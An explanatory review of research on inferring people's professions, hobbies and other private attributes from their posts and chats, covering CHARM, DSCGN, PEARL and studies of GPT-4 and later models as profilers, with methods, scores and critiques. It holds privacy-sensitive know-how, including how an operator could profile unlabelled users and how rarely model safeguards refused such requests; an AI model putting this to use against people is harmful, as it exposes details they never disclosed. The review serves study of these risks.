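*Exploring Personal Knowledge Extraction from Conversations with CHARM* (Tigunova, Mirza and colleagues, 2021) presents a website that lets people try CHARM on themselves. In one mode, a chatbot asks five questions, such as how users start their day at work, and the users answer without naming their job. In the other, users paste in their own social media posts. The site then highlights the words CHARM relied on, lists the 10 documents that matched best and gives the top five guesses. Users can delete some of the text and run it again to see whether the guess changes.

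Tigunova writes in her dissertation that systems like CHARM could endanger privacy, and that people should be able to see which parts of their writing reveal personal information. CHARM suits this purpose because its query and documents are in plain words. A HAM's attention weights provide similar information, but a classifier that maps text directly to probabilities doesn't show the reasons for its predictions.

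Her main example uses prepared answers from an imaginary baker. CHARM chose the query "kitchen restaurant cakes pastry foods almonds sugar bread restaurant". Averaging the document scores gave baker 0.91 on the site's scale from 0 to 1 and the runner-up, barista, 0.19. The scale helps compare the guesses, but 0.91 doesn't mean CHARM would be right in 91% of such cases.

The top document was the Wikipedia page on the "stage", an internship for cooks, which the automatic labeling had filed under student. When CHARM used only each profession's highest document score, that page gave student a score of 0.77, close to baker's 0.89. Averaging over many pages reduces the effect of such mistakes.

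Query length also affected the scores. With 25 words, baker and barista tied at 0.85 because the extra words matched pages about several food jobs. With two words, "bread" and "ovens", baker still scored 0.88. The system's developers wrote this one example themselves, so the answers were probably clearer than most people's. But it suggests that a user who deletes most of the telltale words could leave enough for a correct guess.

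### Wikipedia pages as stand-in labels

CHARM still needs labeled users to learn which words to pick. In 2022, Liu and colleagues removed that requirement with DSCGN, which learns from labels it creates itself. The acronym refers to parts of the method, including distant supervision (labeling data automatically from an outside source), label guessing and a noise-robust loss function.

Wikipedia provides the labeled texts. The page titled "Dentist" and the pages in a related category serve as examples of text about dentists. DSCGN then trains BERT to predict the profession for each page, as if the page were a labeled user. The weakness is that an encyclopedia article about dentists doesn't read like a dentist complaining on Reddit about a long day.

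To bring in the language of the posts, DSCGN also labels single words. Whenever a profession such as "dentist" occurs in a post or a Wikipedia page, BERT lists the 50 words most likely to appear in that position. The 100 words that come up most often across all these lists form the vocabulary of the profession, after DSCGN has removed function words such as "the" and words that fit many professions. BERT then makes a list of 50 substitutes for every other word in the texts as well. The similarity between an occurrence of a word w and a profession a is the share of the profession's vocabulary that appears among the word's substitutes:

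Sim(w, a) = |C_w ∩ V_a| / |V_a|

Here C_w is the set of substitutes for w, V_a is the profession's vocabulary, ∩ means the words two sets have in common, and vertical bars mean the number of words in a set. If the similarity is above 0.4, that occurrence of w becomes a training example for the profession.

Suppose 45 of the 50 substitutes for "orthodontist" in some post also belong to the 100-word vocabulary for dentist. The similarity is 0.45, and the word becomes an example for dentist. With 30 matches, the similarity would be 0.30, and DSCGN would ignore the word. The threshold is strict because 50 substitutes can cover at most half of a full 100-word vocabulary, which limits the similarity to 0.5.

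The rule favors words that could replace "dentist" in a sentence, mostly the names of similar jobs. The word "drill" is a strong cue, but its substitutes would be other tools, so it would probably fail the test. DSCGN would have to learn about drills from the Wikipedia pages. BERT makes a new list of substitutes for each occurrence of a word, so the same word can count as a cue in one sentence and not in another.

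### A loss that tolerates wrong labels

Automatic labels contain errors, such as the cooking internship labeled "student". Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong its answers are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. Because this loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, the examples whose labels the model rates least likely have the most influence on training. This is useful when the labels are correct, since those are the examples the model still has to learn, but many of them are mislabeled when the labels are automatic.

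DSCGN uses a version of generalized cross-entropy, which has an upper limit. Written out for all training examples t, the loss is

L = Σ ξ(t) × (1 − p_t^q) / q

where p_t is the probability the model gives to the label of example t, and q is a setting between 0 and 1, which Liu and colleagues fixed at 0.4. The weight ξ(t) is 1 for a Wikipedia page and equals the similarity score for a single word, so a word that barely passed the threshold counts less than half as much as a page. The paper prints a minus sign in front of the sum. That must be a misprint, because minimizing the loss would then push the model away from the labels.

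| Probability given to the label | Cross-entropy | DSCGN's loss before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.10 |

DSCGN's loss is close to cross-entropy when the model already agrees with the label. The two separate when the model strongly disagrees, and DSCGN's loss never exceeds 1/q, or 2.5. Their gradients, which determine how strongly each example changes the model, differ more. DSCGN's gradient is p^q times the cross-entropy gradient, so it is 96% as strong at p = 0.9 but only 16% as strong at p = 0.01. This limits the influence of mislabeled pages, but also of correctly labeled pages whose labels the model gives a low probability.

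After training, DSCGN joins all of a user's posts into one text, and BERT returns a probability for each profession. BERT can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so it may have processed only part of the longer posting histories.

### How much DSCGN gained

DSCGN scored an MRR of 0.44 for professions and 0.29 for hobbies. Liu and colleagues compared it with 12 other methods and reported a lead of about 9 points (0.09) or more for professions, measured against CHARM's 0.35 with Wikipedia category pages. Their results table covers only the two Wikipedia collections and omits the 0.41 that CHARM had reached with web search results. DSCGN leads CHARM's best published scores by 3 points for professions and 2 for hobbies. The paper reports no significance tests, so these smaller leads could be partly luck.

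DSCGN's 3-point lead over CHARM is a larger advance than it appears, because CHARM learned from thousands of labeled users and DSCGN used none. DSCGN also came within 6 points of the supervised BERT model's 0.50, although BERT was tested on fewer users. It hardly depended on a large document collection. Using only the Wikipedia pages about the professions themselves, it scored 0.43, while CHARM scored at most 0.29 with the same pages.

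Liu and colleagues then removed parts of DSCGN one at a time to see what each contributed. They used the Wikipedia category pages for professions and the single pages for hobbies.

| Version of DSCGN | MRR, professions | MRR, hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Without weighting by similarity | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Without label guessing for words | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Without Wikipedia labels | 0.06 | 0.04 |

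Most of DSCGN's performance came from Wikipedia. Without label guessing, DSCGN amounts to a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia pages with a forgiving loss. This version scored 0.38 for professions, slightly above CHARM's score with the category pages and labeled users. Label guessing added 6 points for professions but only 2 for hobbies.

Without the Wikipedia labels, both scores fell to chance, probably because DSCGN classifies a user's posts as a whole and the Wikipedia pages are its only labeled examples of whole texts. Training on single words alone would not teach it to classify a complete text. The result therefore doesn't prove that the posts contain too little information to make predictions without Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues later reported that PEARL, which doesn't use Wikipedia, outscored DSCGN.

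## PEARL: predicting from unlabeled conversations alone

DSCGN learned from Wikipedia what dentists and lawyers write about. PEARL, which appeared in conference proceedings in June 2023, has to learn this from the users' own posts. Liu and colleagues start from the observation that if "court", "legal" and "constitution" keep turning up together in the same people's writing, those people probably have the same job. A program can find this pattern by counting, without any information about what a court is. Cheng, Yan and colleagues make the same point in *BTM* about "ipad" and "iphone". Someone who knew neither word could still tell from how often they occur together that they probably belong to one topic.

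Counting alone can produce a group of words that contains "court" and "legal", but it can't connect that group with the name "lawyer" rather than "plumber". PEARL gets the connection from BERT, whose embedding for "lawyer" should be closer to "court" than to "pipe". PEARL uses BERT's similarities as a rough first guess, then corrects and extends them by counting.

### A growing word list for each profession

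PEARL averages BERT's embeddings for all the occurrences of a word in the posts to get one embedding per word:

s_w = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Here r₁ to r_N are the embeddings of the N occurrences of the word w. The average for "court" therefore mixes its legal and tennis uses. If a profession's name has several words, PEARL averages those words' embeddings as well.

This step requires every profession's name to appear somewhere in the posts. The CHARM data excludes posts like "I work as a lawyer" but can include ones like "my lawyer told me to wait," so much of what PEARL learns about the word "lawyer" probably comes from clients' posts.

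A profession's name alone says little about the job, so PEARL builds a list of related words for each profession. The list for lawyer starts with "lawyer". PEARL then adds the word whose average embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the profession's, then the next closest, and so on. It skips any word that is already on a list, so "hospital" can't belong to both doctor and nurse. This keeps similar professions distinct, though which of them gets the word seems somewhat arbitrary.

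A list that grows too long starts to include words about other subjects. To detect this, PEARL computes a new embedding for the profession from the whole list, giving more weight to words closer to the profession's name. It then looks up the words nearest to that embedding, as many as the list contains. If fewer than 75% of them are on the list, PEARL stops adding words. Every final list has between 10 and 40 words.

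### Sixty words per user

PEARL joins all of a user's posts into one text and keeps only the 60 words with the highest weights. To weight a word, it measures the distance d between the word's embedding and each profession's embedding, then converts each distance to a closeness, which is 1/(1 + d²) with the settings Liu and colleagues used. It divides each closeness by the sum of the word's closeness to all professions, and the largest resulting share is the word's weight.

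With three professions, a word at squared distances of 1 from lawyer and 4 from both nurse and teacher has closeness values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Its weight is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. A word like "job" might lie at a squared distance of 1 from all three. It is just as close to lawyer, but its weight is only 0.33, the lowest possible with three professions. Words that point to one profession therefore get more weight than words about work in general.

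For this step, PEARL uses the embedding of each occurrence of a word, not the word's average embedding, so "court" can get different weights in tennis and in law.

PEARL next combines the 60 words into pairs, which the topic-model literature calls biterms. If each pair counts once, regardless of order, 60 words make 60 × 59/2 = 1,770 pairs per user, or about 10 million for the 5,812 users in the profession set. Each pair's embedding is the sum of its two words' embeddings, each multiplied by that word's weight, so the more informative word has more influence.

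The pairs can join words from different posts. A user who writes "court" in March and "constitution" in June contributes the pair (court, constitution), just as if both words were in the same sentence.

### The biterm topic model

A topic model is a statistical method that sorts the vocabulary of a text collection into topics. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word, so in a legal topic "court" would have a high probability and "pastry" a very low one. Older topic models treat each document as its own mixture of topics. They do badly on tweets and other short texts because a dozen words form too few combinations to learn from.

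The biterm topic model, first published in 2013, avoids this by pooling word pairs from the whole collection. In a single short post, "court" and "legal" may appear together once or not at all, but across thousands of posts the number of times they do is fairly stable. Cheng and colleagues assume that each pair is generated by drawing a topic at random from a mixture shared by the whole collection, then drawing both words from that topic. Nobody writes this way, but the assumption makes it possible to estimate which topics best explain the observed pairs.

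The answer comes from Gibbs sampling, a procedure that guesses many unknowns by redrawing them one at a time while holding the others fixed. It begins by giving every pair a random topic. Then it takes one pair out of the counts, calculates how well each topic suits it, draws a new topic according to those probabilities, and puts the pair back. After going through all the pairs many times, it usually settles into topics whose words belong together. For a pair of words w₁ and w₂, the probability of topic z is proportional to

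(n_z + α) × (n₁ + β) × (n₂ + β) / (N_z + Wβ)²

- n_z is the number of pairs that currently have topic z.
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times w₁ and w₂ occur in those pairs.
- N_z is the number of words in those pairs, counting repeats.
- W is the number of distinct words in the vocabulary.
- α and β are small constants that keep a count of zero from ruling a topic out for good.

The factor n_z + α favors topics that already have many pairs. The rest of the formula multiplies the two words' shares of the topic, so it is large only if both words are common in that topic. Cheng and colleagues' exact formula has N_z + Wβ + 1 in place of one of the two identical factors in the denominator. PEARL's version omits the + 1, which makes almost no difference when the counts are large.

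The person running the model chooses the number of topics. Choosing 71 topics for 71 professions doesn't help by itself, because any given topic could turn out to be about law, video games or the weather.

### Tying each topic to a profession

PEARL assigns one topic to each profession before the sampling starts and then multiplies the formula by a similarity score:

P′(c) ∝ Ω(b, c) × P(c)

P(c) is the biterm topic model's probability for profession c, and Ω(b, c) is initially the cosine similarity between the embeddings of pair b and the profession. The similarity pushes pairs like (court, legal) toward the topic reserved for lawyers, so that topic comes to represent lawyers.

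Liu and colleagues took the idea from SeedBTM, a model described in *Dataless Short Text Classification Based on Biterm Topic Model and Word Embeddings* (2020). SeedBTM multiplies each word's probability in a topic by that word's similarity to a few seed words supplied by the user. It also sets a small positive minimum for the similarities, because a negative cosine would produce a negative probability. The PEARL paper mentions no such minimum, perhaps because cosines between BERT embeddings are seldom negative.

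PEARL goes over all the pairs 50 times and then replaces the similarity scores. The new score for a pair is the product of the probabilities of its two words in the profession's topic:

Ω(b, c) = ψ(w₁|c) × ψ(w₂|c), where ψ(w|c) = (n_w + β) / (N_c + Wβ)

Here n_w is the number of times w occurs in the topic's pairs. PEARL then runs another 50 passes with the new scores, repeating the cycle for 20 rounds, or 1,000 passes in all.

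After the first round, BERT's similarities no longer appear in the formula and matter only through how they sorted the pairs at the start. The new scores come from the same counts that P(c) already uses, so from the second round on, PEARL in effect uses the evidence from the two words twice. This makes its assignments more decisive, even if the counts are wrong.

### One pair, worked through

In an invented example with three professions, the word pair (court, legal) has a similarity of 0.8 to lawyer, 0.5 to nurse and 0.6 to teacher. Random assignment initially spreads all words about evenly over the professions, so the counts cancel out and only the similarities matter. They add up to 1.9, so lawyer gets a probability of 0.8/1.9, or 42%.

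Suppose after some more passes, each profession's topic contains 200 words (100 pairs). The vocabulary has 1,000 distinct words, and β is 0.01, the value Liu and colleagues used. The table gives the other counts.

| | Lawyer | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to (court, legal) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability with even counts | 42% | 26% | 32% |
| Later count of "court" | 8 | 0 | 1 |
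| Later count of "legal" | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| (n₁ + β)(n₂ + β) | 48.14 | 0.0101 | 1.02 |
| Multiplied by similarity | 38.51 | 0.005 | 0.61 |
| Probability with later counts | 98.4% | 0.01% | 1.6% |

The denominator is (200 + 1,000 × 0.01)², or 210², for all three professions, and each has the same number of pairs, so those factors cancel. The probability for lawyer is 38.51/39.13, or about 98%.

The counts alone would have given 97.9%. By this stage BERT's similarities hardly matter, but at the start they were the only thing that favored lawyer. Small early leads grow because each pair assigned to lawyer raises the counts for the next one. In a simplified case where every pair containing either word has the same three similarities and the professions' totals stay equal, lawyer's share would rise from 42% to 60%, 85% and 99% over four passes.

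If PEARL now used these counts to replace the similarities, lawyer's score would be (8.01/210) × (6.01/210), or 0.0011, and teacher's would be 0.000023. A draw with the new scores and the same counts would pick lawyer with a probability above 99.9%.

The process can also amplify mistakes. If BERT's similarities assigned most pairs containing "shift" to nurse when baristas had written most of them, the counts would reinforce the error. Only pairs of "shift" with a strong barista word, such as "espresso", would counteract it.

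### From pairs to a ranking

The sampling ignores who wrote each pair. Users come back in at the end, when PEARL calculates the probability of each profession for each of a user's pairs and averages the results:

P(c|u) = P(c|b₁) × P(b₁|u) + P(c|b₂) × P(b₂|u) + …

P(b|u) is the share of user u's pairs that are pair b, and P(c|b) is computed from the learned word probabilities and the overall frequency of each profession's topic. If a user had only four pairs, with probabilities for lawyer of 98%, 90%, 40% and 10%, the average for lawyer would be 59.5%. PEARL ranks the professions by this average.

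A single revealing word has limited influence under this scheme because it occurs in only 59 of the 1,770 pairs. If ten of a user's 60 words are legal terms, 45 pairs contain two legal words, 500 contain one, and the other 1,225 contain none and may suggest any profession. The method works because a lawyer's legal words all suggest the same profession, while the other words suggest many different ones.

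### Results

PEARL scored an MRR of 0.49 on professions and 0.31 on hobbies, compared with chance levels of 0.07 and 0.04. Liu and colleagues also tested PEARL with parts removed, as well as five text classifiers that need no labeled texts. The table lists DSCGN's results with whichever Wikipedia collection gave it better scores.

| System | MRR, professions | nDCG, professions | MRR, hobbies | nDCG, hobbies |
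|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| PEARL, one round only | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| PEARL without the topic model | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| DSCGN | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| X-Class | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| SeedBTM | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| ConWea | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| LOTClass | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ClassKG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

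Without the topic model, PEARL uses only BERT's similarities between word pairs and professions, and this version scored 0.41 on professions. CHARM, with its thousands of labeled users, scored at most 0.35 with Wikipedia pages and reached 0.41 only with web search results. Measured from chance level, BERT's similarities account for about four fifths of PEARL's score on professions and 70% of its score on hobbies. Counting word pairs, the method's main idea, accounts for the rest. Liu and colleagues couldn't test the topic model without the similarities because its topics would have had no names.

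With a single round, PEARL is about level with DSCGN, so its lead of 5 points of MRR on professions and 2 on hobbies comes from the later rounds. Because Gibbs sampling starts from random assignments, its results vary slightly between runs. The paper gives one score per test and no spread over repeated runs, so the 2-point lead on hobbies could be luck.

PEARL also came close to the BERT classifier that the CHARM team trained on labeled users, with its 0.50 for professions and 0.35 for hobbies. The comparison is loose because that classifier was tested on only a tenth of the users, but labels seem to have helped little with professions and somewhat more with hobbies.

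### Why three classifiers learned nothing

ConWea, LOTClass and ClassKG scored at chance on the Reddit data, although they do well elsewhere. *Text Classification Using Label Names Only*, the paper that introduced LOTClass, reports accuracy of around 90% on four standard tests, working from at most three words per class. Liu and colleagues also compared PEARL with the five classifiers on 20News, a collection of 17,817 texts about computers, sports, science, politics or religion. They ran SeedBTM and ClassKG themselves and took the other three scores from the paper that introduced X-Class. ClassKG reached a micro-F1 of 83.8 out of 100, just behind PEARL's 84.1. (Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all texts before calculating F1, while macro-F1 gives every class equal weight. PEARL's lead in macro-F1 was 83.7 to 82.7.)

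The number of classes must be part of the explanation. 20News has five, with more than 3,500 texts in each on average, while the profession set has 71, with about 82 users in each. The texts also differ, since a message in a sports group is usually about sports, but most of what a plumber posts has nothing to do with plumbing.

The three classifiers that failed may have done so for a more specific reason, which Liu and colleagues don't discuss. They create their own training labels, starting from the class names or from words associated with them. This is sensible for news, where a text that contains "politics" is often about politics. But in the Reddit data, the posts in which many dentists stated their profession have been removed, so the people who still mention dentists may mostly be patients. A program that labeled those patients as dentists and trained on its own guesses would get steadily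 worse. X-Class, SeedBTM and PEARL rely more on similarities in meaning, and all three scored well above chance.

SeedBTM did far worse than PEARL even when PEARL ran for only one round. The two use nearly the same sampling formula, so the 12-point gap on professions probably comes from their inputs. PEARL uses BERT's context-dependent embeddings and keeps just 60 words per user, whereas SeedBTM uses one fixed embedding per word. Liu and colleagues also put SeedBTM at a disadvantage by giving it only the name of each profession as a seed word, though it can use several.

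The topic model's pair counts helped about as much on 20News as on Reddit. Without the topic model, PEARL's micro-F1 fell from 84.1 to 68.5. Chance is about 20 with five classes, so the pair counts contributed roughly a quarter of the score above chance, compared with a fifth on professions and 30% on hobbies.

### What "no labels and no external data" means in practice

Liu and colleagues say PEARL has only unlabeled utterances. This is correct in that it wasn't given any user's job and didn't consult Wikipedia or the web while it ran, but it also used several other kinds of knowledge.

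PEARL builds its word lists from the names of the 71 professions, so the choice of names matters a good deal. A name that is ambiguous or rare in the posts would get a poor list, and a name missing from the posts would get none.

BERT is a much larger source of outside knowledge. It was trained on text that included the English Wikipedia and thousands of books, and PEARL draws on that training when it places "court" near "lawyer". DSCGN takes encyclopedia pages about dentists as input, while PEARL uses a model already trained on such pages. This makes PEARL more practical, since anyone can download BERT and nobody has to collect pages for each new attribute. But the ablation shows how much PEARL depends on BERT, and the scores don't show what a program without pretraining could learn from 6,000 people's posts.

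The choice of users gave PEARL some additional information. It learned its topics from the test users, all of whom had one of the 71 professions. If a company applied it to all its customers, PEARL would also have to assign word pairs from retired people, children and people in unlisted jobs to the 71 topics, which would probably make the topics less distinct.

PEARL's settings raise a similar problem. Researchers normally choose settings, such as the number of words to keep per user, with a validation set, a group of labeled examples kept out of the final score. Liu and colleagues describe no validation set. They varied the number of words and the number of sampling passes directly on the profession and hobby data, using the labels to score each variant. Performance was stable above 50 words for professions and above 60 for hobbies, and they used 60. The number of passes made little difference.

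This stability makes it unlikely that the result came from a lucky choice of those two settings. The paper has no such check for the other settings, including the 75% rule for word lists and the number of rounds. Someone with only unlabeled chat logs couldn't draw these curves and would have to trust that settings that worked for Reddit posts of 10 to 40 words also work for long requests to a chatbot.

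PEARL needs many people's messages to learn its topics, because pairs like (court, legal) stand out only when a number of lawyers have written them. Once it has learned the topics, its final formula needs only the word probabilities, so it should be able to rank professions for a new person from that person's words alone. Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

The test was harder than real use in one respect, because the CHARM team had removed the explicit assertions that a real chat log still contains. An operator could search for "I work as a nurse", treat the users who wrote it as labeled, and train a classifier to predict the professions of the rest. To rank the likely professions of people who never state theirs, an operator needs a list of jobs, a large store of messages and freely available software, including PEARL's code, which Liu and colleagues have published.

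### Newer models and newer data

There seems to be no published study that runs a language model from 2025 or 2026 on PEARL's two data sets. Today's models are far more capable than BERT, so a current model would very likely score higher than the 0.49 and 0.31 reported in 2022, though how much higher is unknown.

Later researchers have mostly built new datasets. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) follows 250 Reddit users who were active in several forums, with an average of 857 posts and other activities each. Such heavy users are more exposed than ordinary ones, according to the study. All the data dates from January to May 2024, so the tested models were less likely to have trained on it. PEARL's data, by contrast, consists of public posts from 2006 to 2018. A current model may have trained on some of them, including the deleted posts in which users named their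 jobs, and a high score could then partly reflect memorization.

*VIBE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a chatbot's records, with 12,239 dialogues and two to four sessions per user. It trained two 8-billion-parameter language models to recover a user's occupation, personality and type of vocational interest. It kept 32 occupations out of the training data for the test, much as CHARM had done. The models could recover most attributes, but had more trouble with occupation when the test data differed from the training data. They learned from labeled dialogues, so their results don't directly test PEARL's claim.

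Dataset size is no longer the obstacle. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on inference from transcribed speech, lists the main text datasets, including RedDust and SynthPAI. For RedDust, Tigunova and colleagues labeled more than 300,000 Reddit users by profession, hobby, family status, age and gender. SynthPAI has over 7,800 Reddit-style comments written by language models playing invented people. Researchers can publish data about invented people freely and know every correct answer. It is harder to establish whether invented people reveal personal details in the same way as real ones, although SynthPAI's developers did check their conclusions against real data.

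## General-purpose language models as profilers

CHARM, DSCGN and PEARL are research software that takes some skill to run, but by 2023 anyone could paste a stranger's posts into a general-purpose chatbot and ask what the writer did for a living. The chatbot didn't need a list of possible answers or posts from other people. The same reply could include guesses about the writer's age, income and home town, with reasons.

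Staab and colleagues showed that a program no longer needed specialized training to profile writers accurately. In 2018, PAN, a yearly competition in text forensics, asked entrants to tell from 100 tweets whether the writer was a man or a woman. The best program for English text was trained on 3,000 labeled accounts and was right 82% of the time. GPT-4, with no training for the task, was right for 1,715 of 1,900 accounts, or 90%. The comparison is rough because the researchers couldn't get the competition's test set and tested GPT-4 on accounts from the training set instead.

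### The 2023 Reddit experiment

Staab and colleagues ran their main test on 520 random Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, about 11 per person. They used only comments from 381 forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, rating each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. In one of their made-up examples, a writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at age six, so inferring the writer's age has difficulty 2. If the writer mentions only being in first grade at the time, the difficulty is 3. The researchers could search the web for labels at difficulty 4 and 5.

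They then gave the comments to nine language models, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Each model had to make three guesses per attribute, starting with the most likely, and explain its reasoning. The researchers scored the guesses only against the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. GPT-4 did best, with a top-1 accuracy of 85.5% and a top-3 accuracy of 95.2%.

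| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4's top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of attributes. Sex and relationship status have few possible answers, and together they make up 42% of the labels. Without them, GPT-4's top-1 accuracy would be about 78%. Occupation accounts for only 7% of the labels.

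Since the comments were public, the models might have seen them in training. To check, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and compared the continuations with what the users had written. The few close matches were things that appear all over the internet, such as well-known jokes and web addresses. The researchers couldn't run this check on the Claude models.

The companies' safeguards rarely blocked the requests. The Llama 2 and OpenAI models refused none of them, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

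### Inside the occupation score

GPT-4 got 53 of 74 labels right, an accuracy of 71.6%. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 60% and 81%.

Many of the 74 cases also needed little inference. The researchers originally found 79 occupations, 45 of them at the easiest level, and 43 of those 45 remained after they dropped the uncertain labels. In their example of an easy case, a writer mentions being an entrepreneur while complaining about the cost of a website. The CHARM team would have deleted such an explicit assertion from its data.

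Staab and colleagues don't report occupation accuracy by difficulty, but their totals imply that GPT-4 got at least 10 of the 31 harder cases right, or 32%. That minimum assumes it got all 43 easy cases right, and it probably missed a few. On a group of five attributes that included occupation, it was right for 85% of the easiest labels. At that rate, it would have got about 37 of the easy occupations and 16 of the harder ones, or roughly half of the cases that called for real inference.

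A model's answer counted as correct if it matched what a researcher had concluded from the same comments and the forum names, which the models didn't see. Nobody asked the Reddit users what they did for a living. The researchers labeled about a quarter of the data twice, and the two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels (90%) that both were at least quite certain of.

The labels also limited the test to people whose occupation a human reader could work out, which the researchers managed for 79 of the 520 profiles. GPT-4 may have guessed some of the other 441 occupations correctly, but there were no labels to score those guesses against. Its 53 correct answers cover 10% of all the profiles. The 71.6% is GPT-4's accuracy on occupations that a careful person could already identify.

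Occupation was an open question, so GPT-4 could answer in its own words. A guess counted as correct if its spelling was close to the label's, or if GPT-4, acting as the grader, judged that the two meant the same thing. A person reviewed only the guesses that failed both checks, so nobody would have caught a wrong guess that GPT-4 had accepted.

### Why 71.6% can't be set beside PEARL's 0.49

PEARL's MRR of 0.49 for professions means that its first guess was right at most about 48% of the time. GPT-4's score was about 1.5 times that figure, but the two tests differ in ways that mostly favored GPT-4. PEARL's input excluded the posts in which users stated their jobs, while more than half of GPT-4's cases were at the easiest level. GPT-4's score also leaves out everyone whose job the researchers couldn't identify.

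The scores are also averaged differently. PEARL's gives each of the 71 professions equal weight, while GPT-4's gives each person equal weight, and 74 people are too few to give a reliable score for each job. PEARL's test was easier in one respect, because it chose from a list that always contained the right answer, while GPT-4 had to name the occupation without a list.

The 2023 study has nothing to compare with PEARL's hobby score of 0.31, because hobbies weren't among its eight attributes.

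A correct guess about someone's job can help a model infer other facts about them. In a separate test on US census records, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts about each person and asked for a missing one. For income, they gave it the person's area, marital status, occupation, citizenship and sex. GPT-4 did almost as well as a classifier trained on about 100,000 records.

### Models against human readers

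Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 did the profiling at a hundredth of the cost of human labelers and 240 times as fast. Labeling the 520 profiles by hand took 112 hours, or about 13 minutes each. At 240 times that speed, GPT-4 would finish all of them in about 28 minutes. But GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds per profile, so handling them one at a time would have taken between 43 minutes and nearly three hours. The estimate therefore assumes that it works on several profiles at once.

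The human hours included rating each label and looking things up, so the speedup was somewhat smaller than it looks. The difference is still large enough to change who can do this kind of profiling. At 13 minutes each, 10,000 profiles would take one person about a year of full-time work, while GPT-4 would take nine hours at the estimated speed.

GPT-4 couldn't outscore the human readers in that study, because their conclusions were used as the correct answers. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *IP-Dialog* by inventing the users. They gave each one random attributes, which could include one of 14 professions and one of 9 hobbies. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then wrote a short conversation between each user and a chatbot, with one exchange hinting at each attribute. It checked whether each hint came across and rewrote those that didn't. One user wants to show photos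 at the next team meeting to make "our pitch" more compelling, which is meant to suggest a sales worker.

Two people each read 50 of these conversations. For every exchange, they picked the kind of attribute it hinted at and then the value, using a fixed list. Three language models did the same task.

| Reader | Right kind of attribute | Right value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 71.2% |
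| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Human readers | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 38.8% |
| Random guessing | 8.3% | 2.0% |

Most errors came from misjudging which kind of attribute an exchange hinted at. When the human readers picked the right kind, they got the value right 85% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude. People were therefore nearly as good as the models at inferring the value, but slightly worse at identifying the kind of attribute.

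With only two human readers, GPT-4o's lead of less than four points could easily be chance. The models may also have had an advantage because GPT-4o had written the hints. In one conversation, a user who mentions "my girlfriends" is supposed to be a woman, and in another, a user who compares a checklist to a film script is supposed to like movies. Human reviewers called both conclusions too arbitrary, but a language model that makes the same associations as GPT-4o would score a point for them. Claude, which comes from a different company, did best, so the models weren't simply recognizing their own writing. Still, models trained on similar text may well share stereotypes.

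Peng and colleagues report one score for all 12 attributes, which include personality traits and health. They don't give separate figures for professions or hobbies.

### Model size and newer models

Larger models were better profilers in 2023. Llama 2's top-1 accuracy on the Reddit profiles rose from 51% with 7 billion parameters to 66% with 70 billion.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide figures for later models in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. They were developing a defense, but first measured how well each model could profile people without it. They used the SynthPAI comments, a new set of real Reddit posts that they labeled by hand, and 525 synthetic examples that the 2023 researchers had published in place of their private Reddit data. The table gives top-1 accuracy across all attributes combined.

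| Model | 2023 synthetic examples | SynthPAI | New Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 45% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 45% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 55% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 71% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 68% | 73% |

The percentages for the new Reddit posts are consistent with a test of only 70 labels, which would make the six-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro a difference of four answers.

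The newer models didn't improve on GPT-4, which scored 74% on the 2023 synthetic examples. GPT-4 had a small advantage because it could also see the question the writer was answering. But each example is just one reply to one question, and some replies may not contain enough information for any reader, however capable, to be sure. The scores therefore don't show that profiling ability stopped improving after 2023. Current models are also much stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025.

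Small models have become more useful to a would-be profiler. Llama 3.1 8B beat the larger but older Llama 2 13B on both synthetic sets and nearly matched it on Reddit. Models of this size run on a single gaming graphics card. A profiler who uses one doesn't have to send the posts to an AI company, which could refuse the request or notice a pattern of misuse.

Yan and colleagues give a separate occupation score only for Llama 2 13B, which identified occupation correctly 51% of the time, apparently in 24 of 47 cases. It scored 74% for location and 36% for age. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its score is little evidence of how well current models infer occupations.

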